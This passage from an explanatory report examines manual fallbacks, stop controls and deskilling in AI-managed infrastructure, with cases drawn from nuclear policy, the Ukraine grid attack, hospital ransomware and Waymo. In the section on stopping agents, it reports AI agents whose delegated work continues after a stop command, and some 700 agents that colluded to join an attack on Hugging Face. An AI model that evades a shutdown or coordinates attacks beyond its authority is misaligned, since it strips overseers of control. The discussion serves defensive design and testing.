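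The staff's paper listed five functions that operators must be able to control by hand: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, closing off the containment building, and keeping that building intact. Each control must operate a whole system, so that an operator doesn't have to work each valve separately in an emergency.

The main change concerned automatic backups. The 1993 policy required a different backup whenever a common-cause failure could disable a safety function. An applicant may now omit that backup by showing that the risk is low enough or that other measures are adequate.

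The industry wanted similar flexibility for the manual controls. Its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had sent the staff proposals, beginning with Campbell's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (2022). The staff refused because operators without independent controls could not perform the critical safety functions by hand if the digital system failed. Applicants could still request exemptions case by case.

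The Commission then went further than its staff. Its marked-up text, the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, limits the requirement to "risk-informed" critical safety functions. It also lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant's design provides a comparable level of safety.

This flexibility could make sense for a new reactor that cools itself without pumps or even lacks a conventional control room. But the staff said in their own paper that there was too little experience to estimate the probability of digital common-cause failures with confidence. A claim that a design is just as safe without independent manual controls may therefore depend heavily on judgement.

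The rules may change again. In December 2025, the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* proposed requiring safety systems to address common-cause failures, while leaving the methods for doing so as guidance. Power Magazine reports that the agency proposed a separate package of 17 changes in July 2026, including more alternatives to prescriptive requirements.

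Infrastructure operators could still borrow an idea from the nuclear policy, which is to judge a backup by whether the same fault could disable it rather than by how old-fashioned it looks. The NRC doesn't require manual controls to be hard-wired, but its guidance is that they should connect downstream of the equipment that might fail. At a pumping station, the hand switch should act directly on the motor's starter, because a switch that sends its command through the faulty controller would be useless.

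Testing is also a doubtful substitute for a backup. Under the NRC's guide, an applicant who relies on testing alone must try every possible combination and sequence of inputs, which is feasible only for very simple devices. If an AI scheduler read just 60 tank levels, each to the nearest percent, there would be roughly 10<sup>120</sup> combinations.

But the nuclear controls are meant to keep the reactor safe, and they may do so by shutting it down. They don't keep electricity flowing to customers, so a plant that satisfies the policy could still leave a city without power.

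### Protection that software can't change

A hard-wired safety system works through physical parts such as wires, relays and springs, without a program. In a water tank, for example, a float can tip over when the water gets too high and break the circuit that powers the pump. No command from the AI can then keep the pump running. Many other safety systems are programmable, and in 2017 attackers put malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

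Hard-wired devices have drawbacks too. A float can jam, a technician can set it at the wrong height, and it cannot adjust for tomorrow's demand. Such devices work best for enforcing a few simple limits that should hold whatever else happens.

In cyber-informed engineering, engineers identify the worst physical consequences that a digital system could cause, then look for changes to the equipment or process that would prevent them even if an attacker controlled the software. Idaho National Laboratory developed much of the approach, and the US Department of Energy published a national strategy for it in 2022. In 2007, the laboratory's researchers had shown that such damage was possible by wrecking a large diesel generator with commands that repeatedly reconnected it to the grid out of step.

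Suddenly closing a large valve in a water system can send a pressure wave through the pipes and burst a main. A firewall makes it harder for an attacker to send a command to do this. A gear that prevents the valve from closing in less than five minutes makes the command much less dangerous, whether it comes from an attacker, a faulty AI or a tired operator.

Under this approach, engineers also plan for operating when digital systems are unavailable or can't be trusted. Simple equipment can make this much easier. If floats started and stopped each pump, crews might need to visit each station only once a day, and the utility's 14 field staff could cover 56 stations instead of 18. The pumps would use more expensive electricity, and engineers would have to prevent too many from starting together. But the utility could maintain the floats without the AI vendor, which would help with lock-in as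 well as outages.

### When should the utility switch away from the AI?

In December 2025, CISA and its partners recommended that operators set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's outputs fall below safety or performance limits. They also recommended that AI-enabled processes be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation, and that existing safety and emergency plans cover how to bypass or replace the AI. They advised operators to ask vendors whether a product can work on site without a constant connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud.

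For the water utility, a threshold might be any tank falling below 30 percent, or demand differing from the forecast by more than 15 percent for three hours. The measurements should come from equipment that doesn't depend on the AI. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors, such as those for vibration or temperature, and against what they can see, hear or otherwise sense themselves.

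A threshold can also be too sensitive. If it were crossed on one ordinary day in 50, the utility would have about seven false alarms a year. Calling out 48 people each time would be expensive, and managers would soon be tempted to loosen the threshold.

*The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, proposes reducing an AI's authority in steps as confidence in it falls. The water utility could first require an operator to approve each timetable, then use only the AI's demand forecast, and finally switch to the printed timetable. A false alarm at the first step would take up only some of the operator's time. The article also argues that after a failed data feed is repaired, staff should check that the AI is working properly before restoring its authority. The proposal is sensible, but the article doesn't report a trial of it.

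The agencies' guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum level of service or duration for a fallback. A utility could write a plan that keeps three stations running for one hour and reasonably claim to have followed the guidance.

### Stopping work that the AI has already handed on

The utility's stop control may not stop work the AI has already scheduled or delegated. When an operator switches the AI off at 10 p.m., all 60 pump controllers may already have stored its timetable for the night. The AI may also have instructed another program to buy electricity and booked a contractor to close a main at 4 a.m. These tasks will go ahead unless someone cancels them.

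Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* gives a hypothetical military example. An operator suspends an AI's authority to redirect shipments and sees a confirmation on the screen, but the AI had delegated work to another agent, which keeps making changes through a separate service. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* similarly argues that stopping an AI that handles payments doesn't cancel an instruction it has already sent to another system or correct a record it has already changed.

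Operators can test whether a stop command halts all of an AI agent's pending work. Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* proposes a drill for internet providers. Staff give a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a queued account update and a pending message to a vendor, and withdraw its permission halfway through. They then check, independently of the agent's own dashboard, that the queued actions stopped, the agent's credentials no longer work and every delegated task ended. The title of his Water Online column, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, applies the same principle to water utilities.

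The stop must also work without the software's cooperation. An AI agent consists of a model and a program, often called a harness, that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an instruction to stop does little if the agent can still use its tools. The article recommends testing agents together as well as separately. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

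A stronger stop removes the AI's ability to act. The pump controllers can reject its credentials, or staff can disconnect its network cable. Gulf News reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers that run their models. After noticing unusual data transfers during a test in July, the UK's AI Security Institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review.

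The NRC guide also mentions a watchdog timer, which puts the equipment into a safe state if a regular signal from the control system stops. The timer has to run independently of the software it monitors. It works well when software freezes, but an AI that sends harmful timetables may keep sending the signal on time.

Cancelling everything at once can do harm. Suppose the AI is moving a district from one main to another and has closed the old valve but not yet opened the new one. Stopping then would cut off the district. Designers therefore need to decide in advance whether each kind of task should finish, go back or hold its position.

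### Do manual controls create new dangers?

Manual controls can give attackers another way in. If engineers can operate pumps from home in an emergency, someone who steals a password may be able to do the same. A hand switch in a roadside cabinet can't be hacked remotely, but someone could break into the cabinet and use it.

In the 2026 attacks on water controllers, hackers used remote connections to change passwords and network addresses, and staff could no longer monitor or control some equipment. This is a reason to keep emergency controls off the internet. The attacks are also a fairly good reason to have such controls, because the extent of the damage depended partly on whether the victims could switch to manual operation, according to an FBI notice quoted by PJ Media.

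Designers can lock the hand controls, add an alarm that sounds when someone opens the cabinet, and record each use. They have to balance these protections against the crew's need for access to the controls and authority to use them, because a crew that can't find the key at night has no fallback. A sealed key at each station, with an alert whenever someone breaks the seal, is a reasonable compromise.

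Human error is harder to remove. Crews who visit 60 stations three times a day make 180 visits daily. If they made a serious mistake on one visit in 200, the utility could expect about 13 such mistakes over a fourteen-day emergency. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically, which contributed to a partial meltdown.

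One way to limit the harm from crew mistakes is to keep the physical limits working in manual mode. A float can still stop the pump before the tank overflows, and a slow gear can prevent a valve from slamming shut. A mistake then wastes some water or electricity but is much less likely to burst a main. Checklists, a second person in each crew and regular practice also help, though they add to the cost.

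A fallback shouldn't give people jobs they can't do in time. Hnatushenko and colleagues describe AI that may adjust a drill every 200 milliseconds, which nobody could do by hand. A better backup for such a task is a simple automatic device that works independently of the AI and that the operator's own staff can repair. People would take over the slower decisions.

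## How fallbacks have performed in real emergencies

The best evidence on fallbacks comes from emergencies in which people had to use them. Most of the well-documented cases involve ordinary software, and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal didn't begin with a software failure. Of the cases in this section, only Waymo's driverless taxis involve an AI that makes operating decisions.

The other cases are therefore an optimistic guide to how fallbacks would perform in AI-managed infrastructure. When ordinary software fails, staff can usually see that it has failed, and some of them have often done its job themselves. If an AI has written a water utility's pump timetables for fifteen years, nobody left at the utility may ever have written one, and the AI might fail by producing timetables that look reasonable but are wrong. The organisations in these cases also wanted their failed systems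 back as soon as possible, so their experience is much better evidence on surviving an outage than on escaping lock-in.

### Closing breakers by hand in Ukraine

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, workers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves (Sobczak and Behr, 2016, *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*). Attackers who had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months were using the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines.

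SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) estimates that about 225,000 customers lost power. (E-ISAC shares security information among North American electricity companies.) The report counts at least 27 disconnected substations but calls that an undercount, and one of the three affected companies alone reported 30.

The attackers also tried to prevent recovery. They wiped operators' workstations. They also overwrote the software in the devices that pass commands from the control room to the substations, so operators could not have closed breakers remotely even if their workstations had been restored. In addition, they cut the backup power at one control centre and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

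Crews went to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. According to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, all customers had electricity again within three to six hours.

The hand controls worked because they did not depend on anything the attackers had destroyed. The job was also easier than running the hypothetical water utility by hand, which would require crews to visit every pump three times a day. The Ukrainian crews could restore a substation in one visit because a breaker stays closed once somebody has closed it and, according to SANS, a distribution network normally keeps supplying power when its control system is down.

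Returning to normal took much longer. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reported that all three companies were still working under constraints two months later, and Sobczak and Behr report that the hardest-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks. This is good evidence that people can run some services without their usual control system for far longer than a few days. Of these cases, this one is also the closest to a test of lock-in, although the companies never tried to give up their control systems for good. The accounts describe ruined equipment and months of extra work but don't estimate the total cost.

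The emergency was milder than it might have been because the day was unusually warm for December, people in the region were used to power cuts, and hospitals had generators. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and reached only a small share of the country's customers. SANS also warned that utilities relying more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their networks this way.

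The basic facts are fairly well established. The US government team relied on interviews and could not examine the technical evidence independently, but SANS and E-ISAC also had malware samples and confirmation from several private companies. The manual controls' contribution to Ukraine's wider success against cyberattacks is less clear. *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (Humphreys, 2024), a report for the US Congress, lists them among several explanations, along with the attackers' mistakes, foreign help and some luck.

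Afterwards, CISA advised operators to rehearse plans that assume the control system is actively working against the plant's safe operation. This is more demanding than planning for a computer that has stopped, and it is sensible preparation for an AI that might keep issuing harmful commands.

### Restarting the Iberian grid

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, summarises the investigation by a panel of 49 experts led by two engineers from unaffected grid operators. The panel blamed a combination of factors, including grid oscillations and gaps in voltage control. Voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another until the grid collapsed. Digital Substation reports that this took about 90 seconds and cut off 25,638 megawatts of demand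 in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal.

Grid operators then had to carry out a black start, which means starting one power station that needs no outside electricity, connecting a small amount of demand to it and keeping the two in balance. This creates a working "island", which operators enlarge and eventually join to others. According to Power Peak Digest, Spain had eight such islands by 15:30. Some first attempts failed, and some lines kept disconnecting. Hydroelectric plants and connections to France and Morocco helped restore supply, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators.

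Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22, just under 12 hours after the blackout began, and Spain's at 04:00, after about 15½ hours. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) gives about 17 hours for the last supplies to return, perhaps because some customers were still waiting after the main grid had recovered.

The blackout affected nearly 60 million people. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* quotes a Spanish newspaper's report that it paralysed telecommunications, roads, railway stations and airports, but not hospitals. Spain's main employers' association estimated the economic loss at about €1.6 billion. Press reports linked several deaths to the blackout, including those of three members of a family in Galicia who inhaled fumes from a backup generator at home.

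Unlike the Ukrainian companies, the Iberian operators were following a standard emergency procedure. Their first attempts still failed, which shows that an established procedure may not work when it is needed. According to Digital Substation, the panel's final report calls for regular black-start tests.

The case also partly supports automation. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that reliance on manual operations had delayed the response before the collapse. People can plan and carry out a restart over 15 hours but can do very little in 90 seconds.

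The Iberian operators had lost the grid but still had their control systems, while the Ukrainian companies had lost remote control but could reconnect their substations to a live national grid. Neither case shows whether people could restart a whole country's grid without their usual software, which would be much harder.

### Hospitals on paper

When ransomware locks a hospital's computers until the hospital pays, staff have to care for patients without them. According to SecureWorld (2024), someone then has to carry laboratory results from place to place, nurses can't monitor patients remotely, and doctors may not know which medicines a patient takes or is allergic to. Ambulances may also go to other hospitals, even with heart attack or stroke patients for whom every minute matters.

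*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) measured the effects of ransomware attacks on US hospitals and their patients by linking a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the public health insurance programme that mostly covers people aged 65 and over. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38 percent.

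Attacked hospitals might have been worse to begin with, so Neprash and colleagues compared changes at these hospitals with changes at hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. For example, if deaths rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per 100 patients in hospitals under attack, and from 3.0 to 3.1 in hospitals not yet attacked, the estimated effect of the attack would be 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0 extra death per 100 patients, an increase of a third.

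Another reason to study patients admitted before the attack is that the attack couldn't have affected who they were. If ambulances take the sickest people elsewhere during an attack, the hospital's later patients will be healthier than usual, which could hide the harm.

The size of the effect is less certain than the published range might suggest. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported the researchers' earlier estimate as an increase of about 20 to 35 percent. In 2023 they also estimated that attacks had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Together these figures imply that around 200 of the affected patients would have died in hospital anyway. Chance can easily move a count of 200 up or down by 28, about twice its square root. By this rough calculation, the extra deaths are probably real, but the true number could be well outside the estimated range.

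The study compares hospitals that had lost their computers with hospitals that still had them, not hospitals with good and bad fallbacks, so it can't show how many lives paper records saved. But it shows that counting patients is a poor way to judge a fallback. A hospital that still treats four-fifths of its usual patients may appear to be coping well while considerably more of them die. The same could be true of a water utility that maintains pressure but can't test the water, so its stated minimum service should include safety as well as quantity.

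Ireland's public health service, the HSE, had to rely on paper for weeks after a cyberattack. On 14 May 2021 criminals encrypted most of its systems, and the HSE switched off the rest to stop the attack from spreading. Staff wrote notes by hand. Emergency departments stayed open with long delays, but hospitals cancelled many scans and appointments. The Rotunda, a maternity hospital in Dublin, initially cancelled most outpatient visits except for women at least 36 weeks pregnant. Some cancer patients had to go to private hospitals for radiotherapy.

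The attackers handed over the decryption key after six days without receiving a ransom, but the HSE did not finish decrypting its servers until 21 September, more than four months after the attack. The direct cost had reached about €80 million by late 2022.

An independent review by PwC found that Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) had been poorly prepared for the 2021 ransomware attack and had relied heavily on the dedication of its staff. Staff used paper to keep care going, but the recovery owed much to the criminals' decision to hand over the decryption key. It was unclear how much data the HSE would have lost without the key, because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

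An organisation with no fallback has very little bargaining power. New Hampshire Public Radio describes a clinic that told its ransom negotiator it could not provide services without its computers. The negotiator got the attackers down from $1.5 million to $435,000 over a weekend, and the clinic was working again by the end of Monday. The water utility's board was in a similar position when its vendor doubled the price, although the vendor was acting legally. Even a fallback that lasts a few weeks could give the board time to refuse the first offer.

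### Norsk Hydro's aluminium plants

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro had mixed results with its fallbacks after ransomware spread through its global network on 19 March 2019. On the day of the attack, it switched to manual operations "as far as possible" (Meyer, 2019, *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by 'Extensive Cyber-Attack'*). Hydro did not pay a ransom and restored its systems from backups.

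Four of the company's five business areas kept production close to normal, although Hydro says this required "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures". The fifth, Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminium into shapes for customers, was running at 60 percent of capacity six days after the attack, according to AlCircle's *Hydro’s Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity*. A day later its three main units had reached 70 to 80 percent, but a fourth unit, Building Systems, was still almost at a standstill. Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019) described production in Extruded Solutions as approaching normal levels.

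The difference probably came partly from how much each business relied on information stored in the company's computers. A smelter produces much the same metal from day to day, so a crew with working controls can carry on. An extrusion plant makes thousands of different shapes to order, so a crew without the order records doesn't know what to make, even if every machine works. For similar reasons, a water utility should keep up-to-date paper records of its maps, valve positions and priority customers, as well as maintaining its hand controls.

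Norsk Hydro estimated that the first full week after the attack cost it NOK 300–350 million, or about $40 million, mostly from lost sales and margins in Extruded Solutions. Argus Media's *Hydro to review strategy after 1Q earnings plunge* gives the same range for the whole first quarter, when the company's underlying earnings were NOK 559 million. If the full loss came out of those earnings, the attack reduced them by more than a third. Hydro later estimated the cost for the first half of the year at NOK 550–650 million.

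The BBC reported that some long-retired workers came back to Hydro in 2019 to help run production lines the old way, while other lines had to stop. A company can't rely on such help. These workers were available because the plants had automated fairly recently, and fewer will be available after another twenty years.

### Waymo's cars in a San Francisco power cut

Waymo runs AI-driven taxis with no human driver in the car. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 electricity customers and turned off traffic lights across the city. ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the power cut began at about 1:09 p.m. and that around 21,000 customers were still without power the next morning.

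Waymo's cars normally treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage in San Francisco, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. The delayed replies added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopping in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

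A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose the cars send 10 requests a minute on an ordinary day, and the company has 30people who each answer one a minute, three times the staff it usually needs. If a power cut raises demand fivefold, to 50 requests a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 20 minutes to reach the front.

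Human drivers went through the same junctions without asking anyone's permission. Each car with a driver adds a person who can make decisions, so the capacity to make them grows with the traffic, while a central team stays the same size. Police officers directed traffic by hand where congestion was worst.

Stopping is also a much better safe state for one car than for a whole fleet, because many stopped cars can block an ambulance or each other. A Stanford CIS analysis noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that remote staff who treat each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because the cars have to move in a particular order.

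Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It says this kept the cars from adding to the congestion or obstructing emergency vehicles. This account comes from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in presenting the problem as temporary and as one it has learned from. Waymo gives no figures for the number of requests or staff or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't check how far the system fell short.

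The company is now giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests, and it may well be the right decision for traffic, but it responds to a shortage of people by relying on them less. If AI-managed services generally respond to overloaded staff this way, each emergency could leave people with fewer decisions to make and less practice at making them.

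A power cut is also a fairly mild test. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a news report carried by LexisNexis that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis would respond properly to an earthquake. An earthquake might damage roads and mobile networks as well as traffic lights, so the cars could need help when nobody can reach them.

A water utility could make the same mistake as Waymo. If an AI scheduler sends an operator an approval request whenever conditions look unusual, a storm could trigger requests for all 60 stations within minutes. The operator could approve them all without looking, or let the tanks run down while checking them. The utility should estimate how many requests a bad day would produce and decide in advance what each station will do if nobody answers.

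### How the cases compare

Four of the six tests of a fallback are the easiest to apply to these cases:

| Case | Independence | Capacity | People | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Good: hand controls worked after attackers had destroyed remote control | Restored supply to all customers | Enough crews to reach the substations | 3 to 6 hours to restore supply, then months in manual mode |
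| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Mostly good: some power stations could start alone, though some attempts failed | None at first, then full supply | Trained operators with working control systems | About 12 hours in Portugal and 15½ in Spain |
| US hospitals under ransomware attack | Partial: staff could write on paper but not see electronic records | 76 to 83 percent of usual patients in the first week, with more deaths | Staff were present, but every task took longer | Patient numbers recovered within 3 weeks |
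| Irish health service, 2021 | Partial, for the same reason | Emergency care continued, but many appointments did not | Depended on exceptional effort | Weeks on paper, 4 months to decrypt every server |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Good in smelting, poor where orders were on the network | Near normal in four of five business areas | Extra labour, including some retired workers | More than a week before the fifth area approached normal |
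| Waymo, 2025 | Poor: the power cut created the need for help everywhere at once | More than 7,000 crossings, but a growing backlog | Too few remote staff for the surge | Delays built up until Waymo paused the service |

Whether a fallback was planned in advance doesn't fully explain whether it worked. Waymo had designed its confirmation requests in advance, and says they had worked well in smaller power cuts. The Iberian restart followed a planned procedure and succeeded after some failed attempts. In Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro, recovery owed a lot to equipment that people could still work by hand and to staff who knew how.

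Old equipment also seems to have helped Ukraine during Russia's missile attacks in 2022 and 2023. Humphreys cites energy officials who credited spare capacity from Soviet times, when the grid served a large part of the Soviet Union's industry and could supply every city by several routes. He notes that this conflicts with an earlier assessment by the International Energy Agency, so the spare capacity may be only part of the explanation. A company trying to save money might well have scrapped this inherited capacity.

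These successes are therefore weak evidence that a fully modernised service would do as well. A utility may have hand switches today only because nobody has yet replaced them. To still have usable ones in twenty years, it has to decide to keep them, pay for their upkeep and make sure staff can still operate them.

The kind of work seems to matter as much as the quality of the plan. People did best when they had to return equipment to a stable state, such as a closed breaker. They had more trouble continuously replacing a computer's work, as nurses did with patient records and Waymo's staff did with confirmations. Pumping water by hand falls between the two, because the tanks give people time but someone has to keep refilling them. The float switches described earlier would make the job more like closing a breaker.

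### The emergencies nobody hears about

These cases can't show how often fallbacks work, because when one works well there is usually nothing to report. SANS's analyst reports seeing many electricity control systems fail without causing an outage, and such events rarely lead to an investigation or even a news story. CISA gives only one sentence to three other Ukrainian organisations that attackers broke into without affecting their operations.

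News coverage can make fallbacks look much less reliable than they are. Suppose fallbacks succeed in 90 of 100 emergencies, and journalists report eight of the ten failures but only two of the successes. Someone who reads all the coverage may conclude that fallbacks fail 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 10 percent.

Selective reporting can also make fallbacks look better than they are. Norsk Hydro published frequent updates about its recovery, but a company that coped badly might have said as little as possible. Larger databases have this problem too. The University of Minnesota reports that 166 of the recorded ransomware attacks on US healthcare organisations (44 percent) disrupted care. In the rest, staff may have had a good fallback, the attackers may have missed the important systems, or nobody may have recorded the disruption.

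None of these cases has a control group for the fallback. Nobody can rerun the Ukrainian attack without hand controls to see how long the blackout would have lasted. The hospital study comes closest, but it isolates the effect of an attack rather than the effect of the fallback. Researchers could compare attacked hospitals that had recently practised working on paper with those that hadn't, but hospitals that practise may also be better managed in other ways.

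Drills could provide better evidence. A regulator could randomly choose which of a utility's districts practise manual operation this year and which practise next year, then test both groups without warning before the second group practises. If the trained districts did no better, the utility would need a different kind of training. Regulators could also require operators to report every switch to manual control, including those that customers don't notice.

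## Whether people keep the skills a fallback needs

Norsk Hydro could call on retired workers who remembered how to run its production lines. A utility that has used an AI scheduler for fifteen years may have working manual switches but nobody who can use them well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft.

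### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who mostly watch the machine and take over when it fails. By then something has usually gone wrong with the plant too, so the operators need more skill than on an ordinary day, but they have had less practice than operators had before the automation.

Bainbridge writes that physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years only watching a plant may control it like a beginner. When changing the output level, she may overshoot and correct, so the output swings around a target she once would have reached smoothly in a few steps. She then can't easily tell whether an odd reading is caused by a fault in the plant or by her misjudging the last correction.

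An operator who takes over suddenly from a machine also lacks recent knowledge of the plant. Operators of hand-run plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but she has to act without that preparation.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. An AI scheduler might make up for a slowly growing leak by pumping a little more each night, until the pumps reach capacity. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because operators rarely have to step in.

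Her paper is mostly an argument, with only a few studies behind it. Testing it requires separating three problems that people often call "deskilling":

| Problem | Example at the water utility | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | A former scheduler can no longer write a good timetable | Regular practice |
| Never learning it | A new operator has only ever approved the AI's timetables | Full training, then practice |
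| Not noticing that it is needed | An operator could write a timetable but doesn't see that the AI's is failing | Independent alarms and planted faults |

### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying.

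The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. As they approached the airport area, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot and in 5 of 48 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows them how to steer turned off.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with hand-flying. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing, and three descended below the published minimum altitude.

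The researchers also secretly disabled the automatic warnings and then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot said that something was wrong, but many didn't work out what. When one altimeter gave false readings, five pilots failed to compare it with the others, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots triggered the warning that the aircraft was about to stall, and half of them did so at least four times.

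Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors. This might mean that following the automation closely preserves skill, or just that attentive people navigate better. The study had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill these pilots had lost. All of them had learned to navigate without automation early in their careers. Casner and colleagues warn that their fairly reassuring result for hand-flying may not hold for pilots who never master it.

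### Doctors who found fewer growths

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using an AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics used it on some days and not on others.

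In colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but something other than AI may have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed time to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have rushed more, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

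The results with AI also fit the idea that the patients had changed. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, lower than their earlier rate without AI. In previous trials, detection rates were about 8 percentage points higher with such systems. Either the AI failed to make up for a real loss of skill, or a smaller share of the later patients had adenomas.

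Lack of practice doesn't easily explain the fall either. The doctors still worked without AI in 648 of the 1,382 later examinations, far more unaided practice than a yearly drill would give a pump operator. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. If so, practising without the system may not be enough to keep performance up.

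A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, found no decline in doctors' skill at a hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. It ran from 2021 to 2023 and analysed 4,712 matched patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. Three years is a better test of lasting effects than three months, but the study covered only one hospital. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result, also notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

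*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same Japanese data, questions whether counting adenomas is the right measure. Doctors in the rooms without AI found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often. According to the letter, AI may distract doctors with tiny growths. A rising detection rate could therefore hide worse performance on the cases that matter most. The data compare work with and without AI, so they don't show that doctors lost skill.

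The two studies conflict, and neither randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not. They justify measuring what staff can do without AI, but they are too weak to show that everyone who works with AI loses skill.

### Programmers who never learned

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

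The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise an AI's work. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which the researchers think is how they learned.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Four participants who only had it write code, which they pasted in, averaged 39 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent and took just two and a half minutes longer. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so keener learners may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember in an emergency years later.

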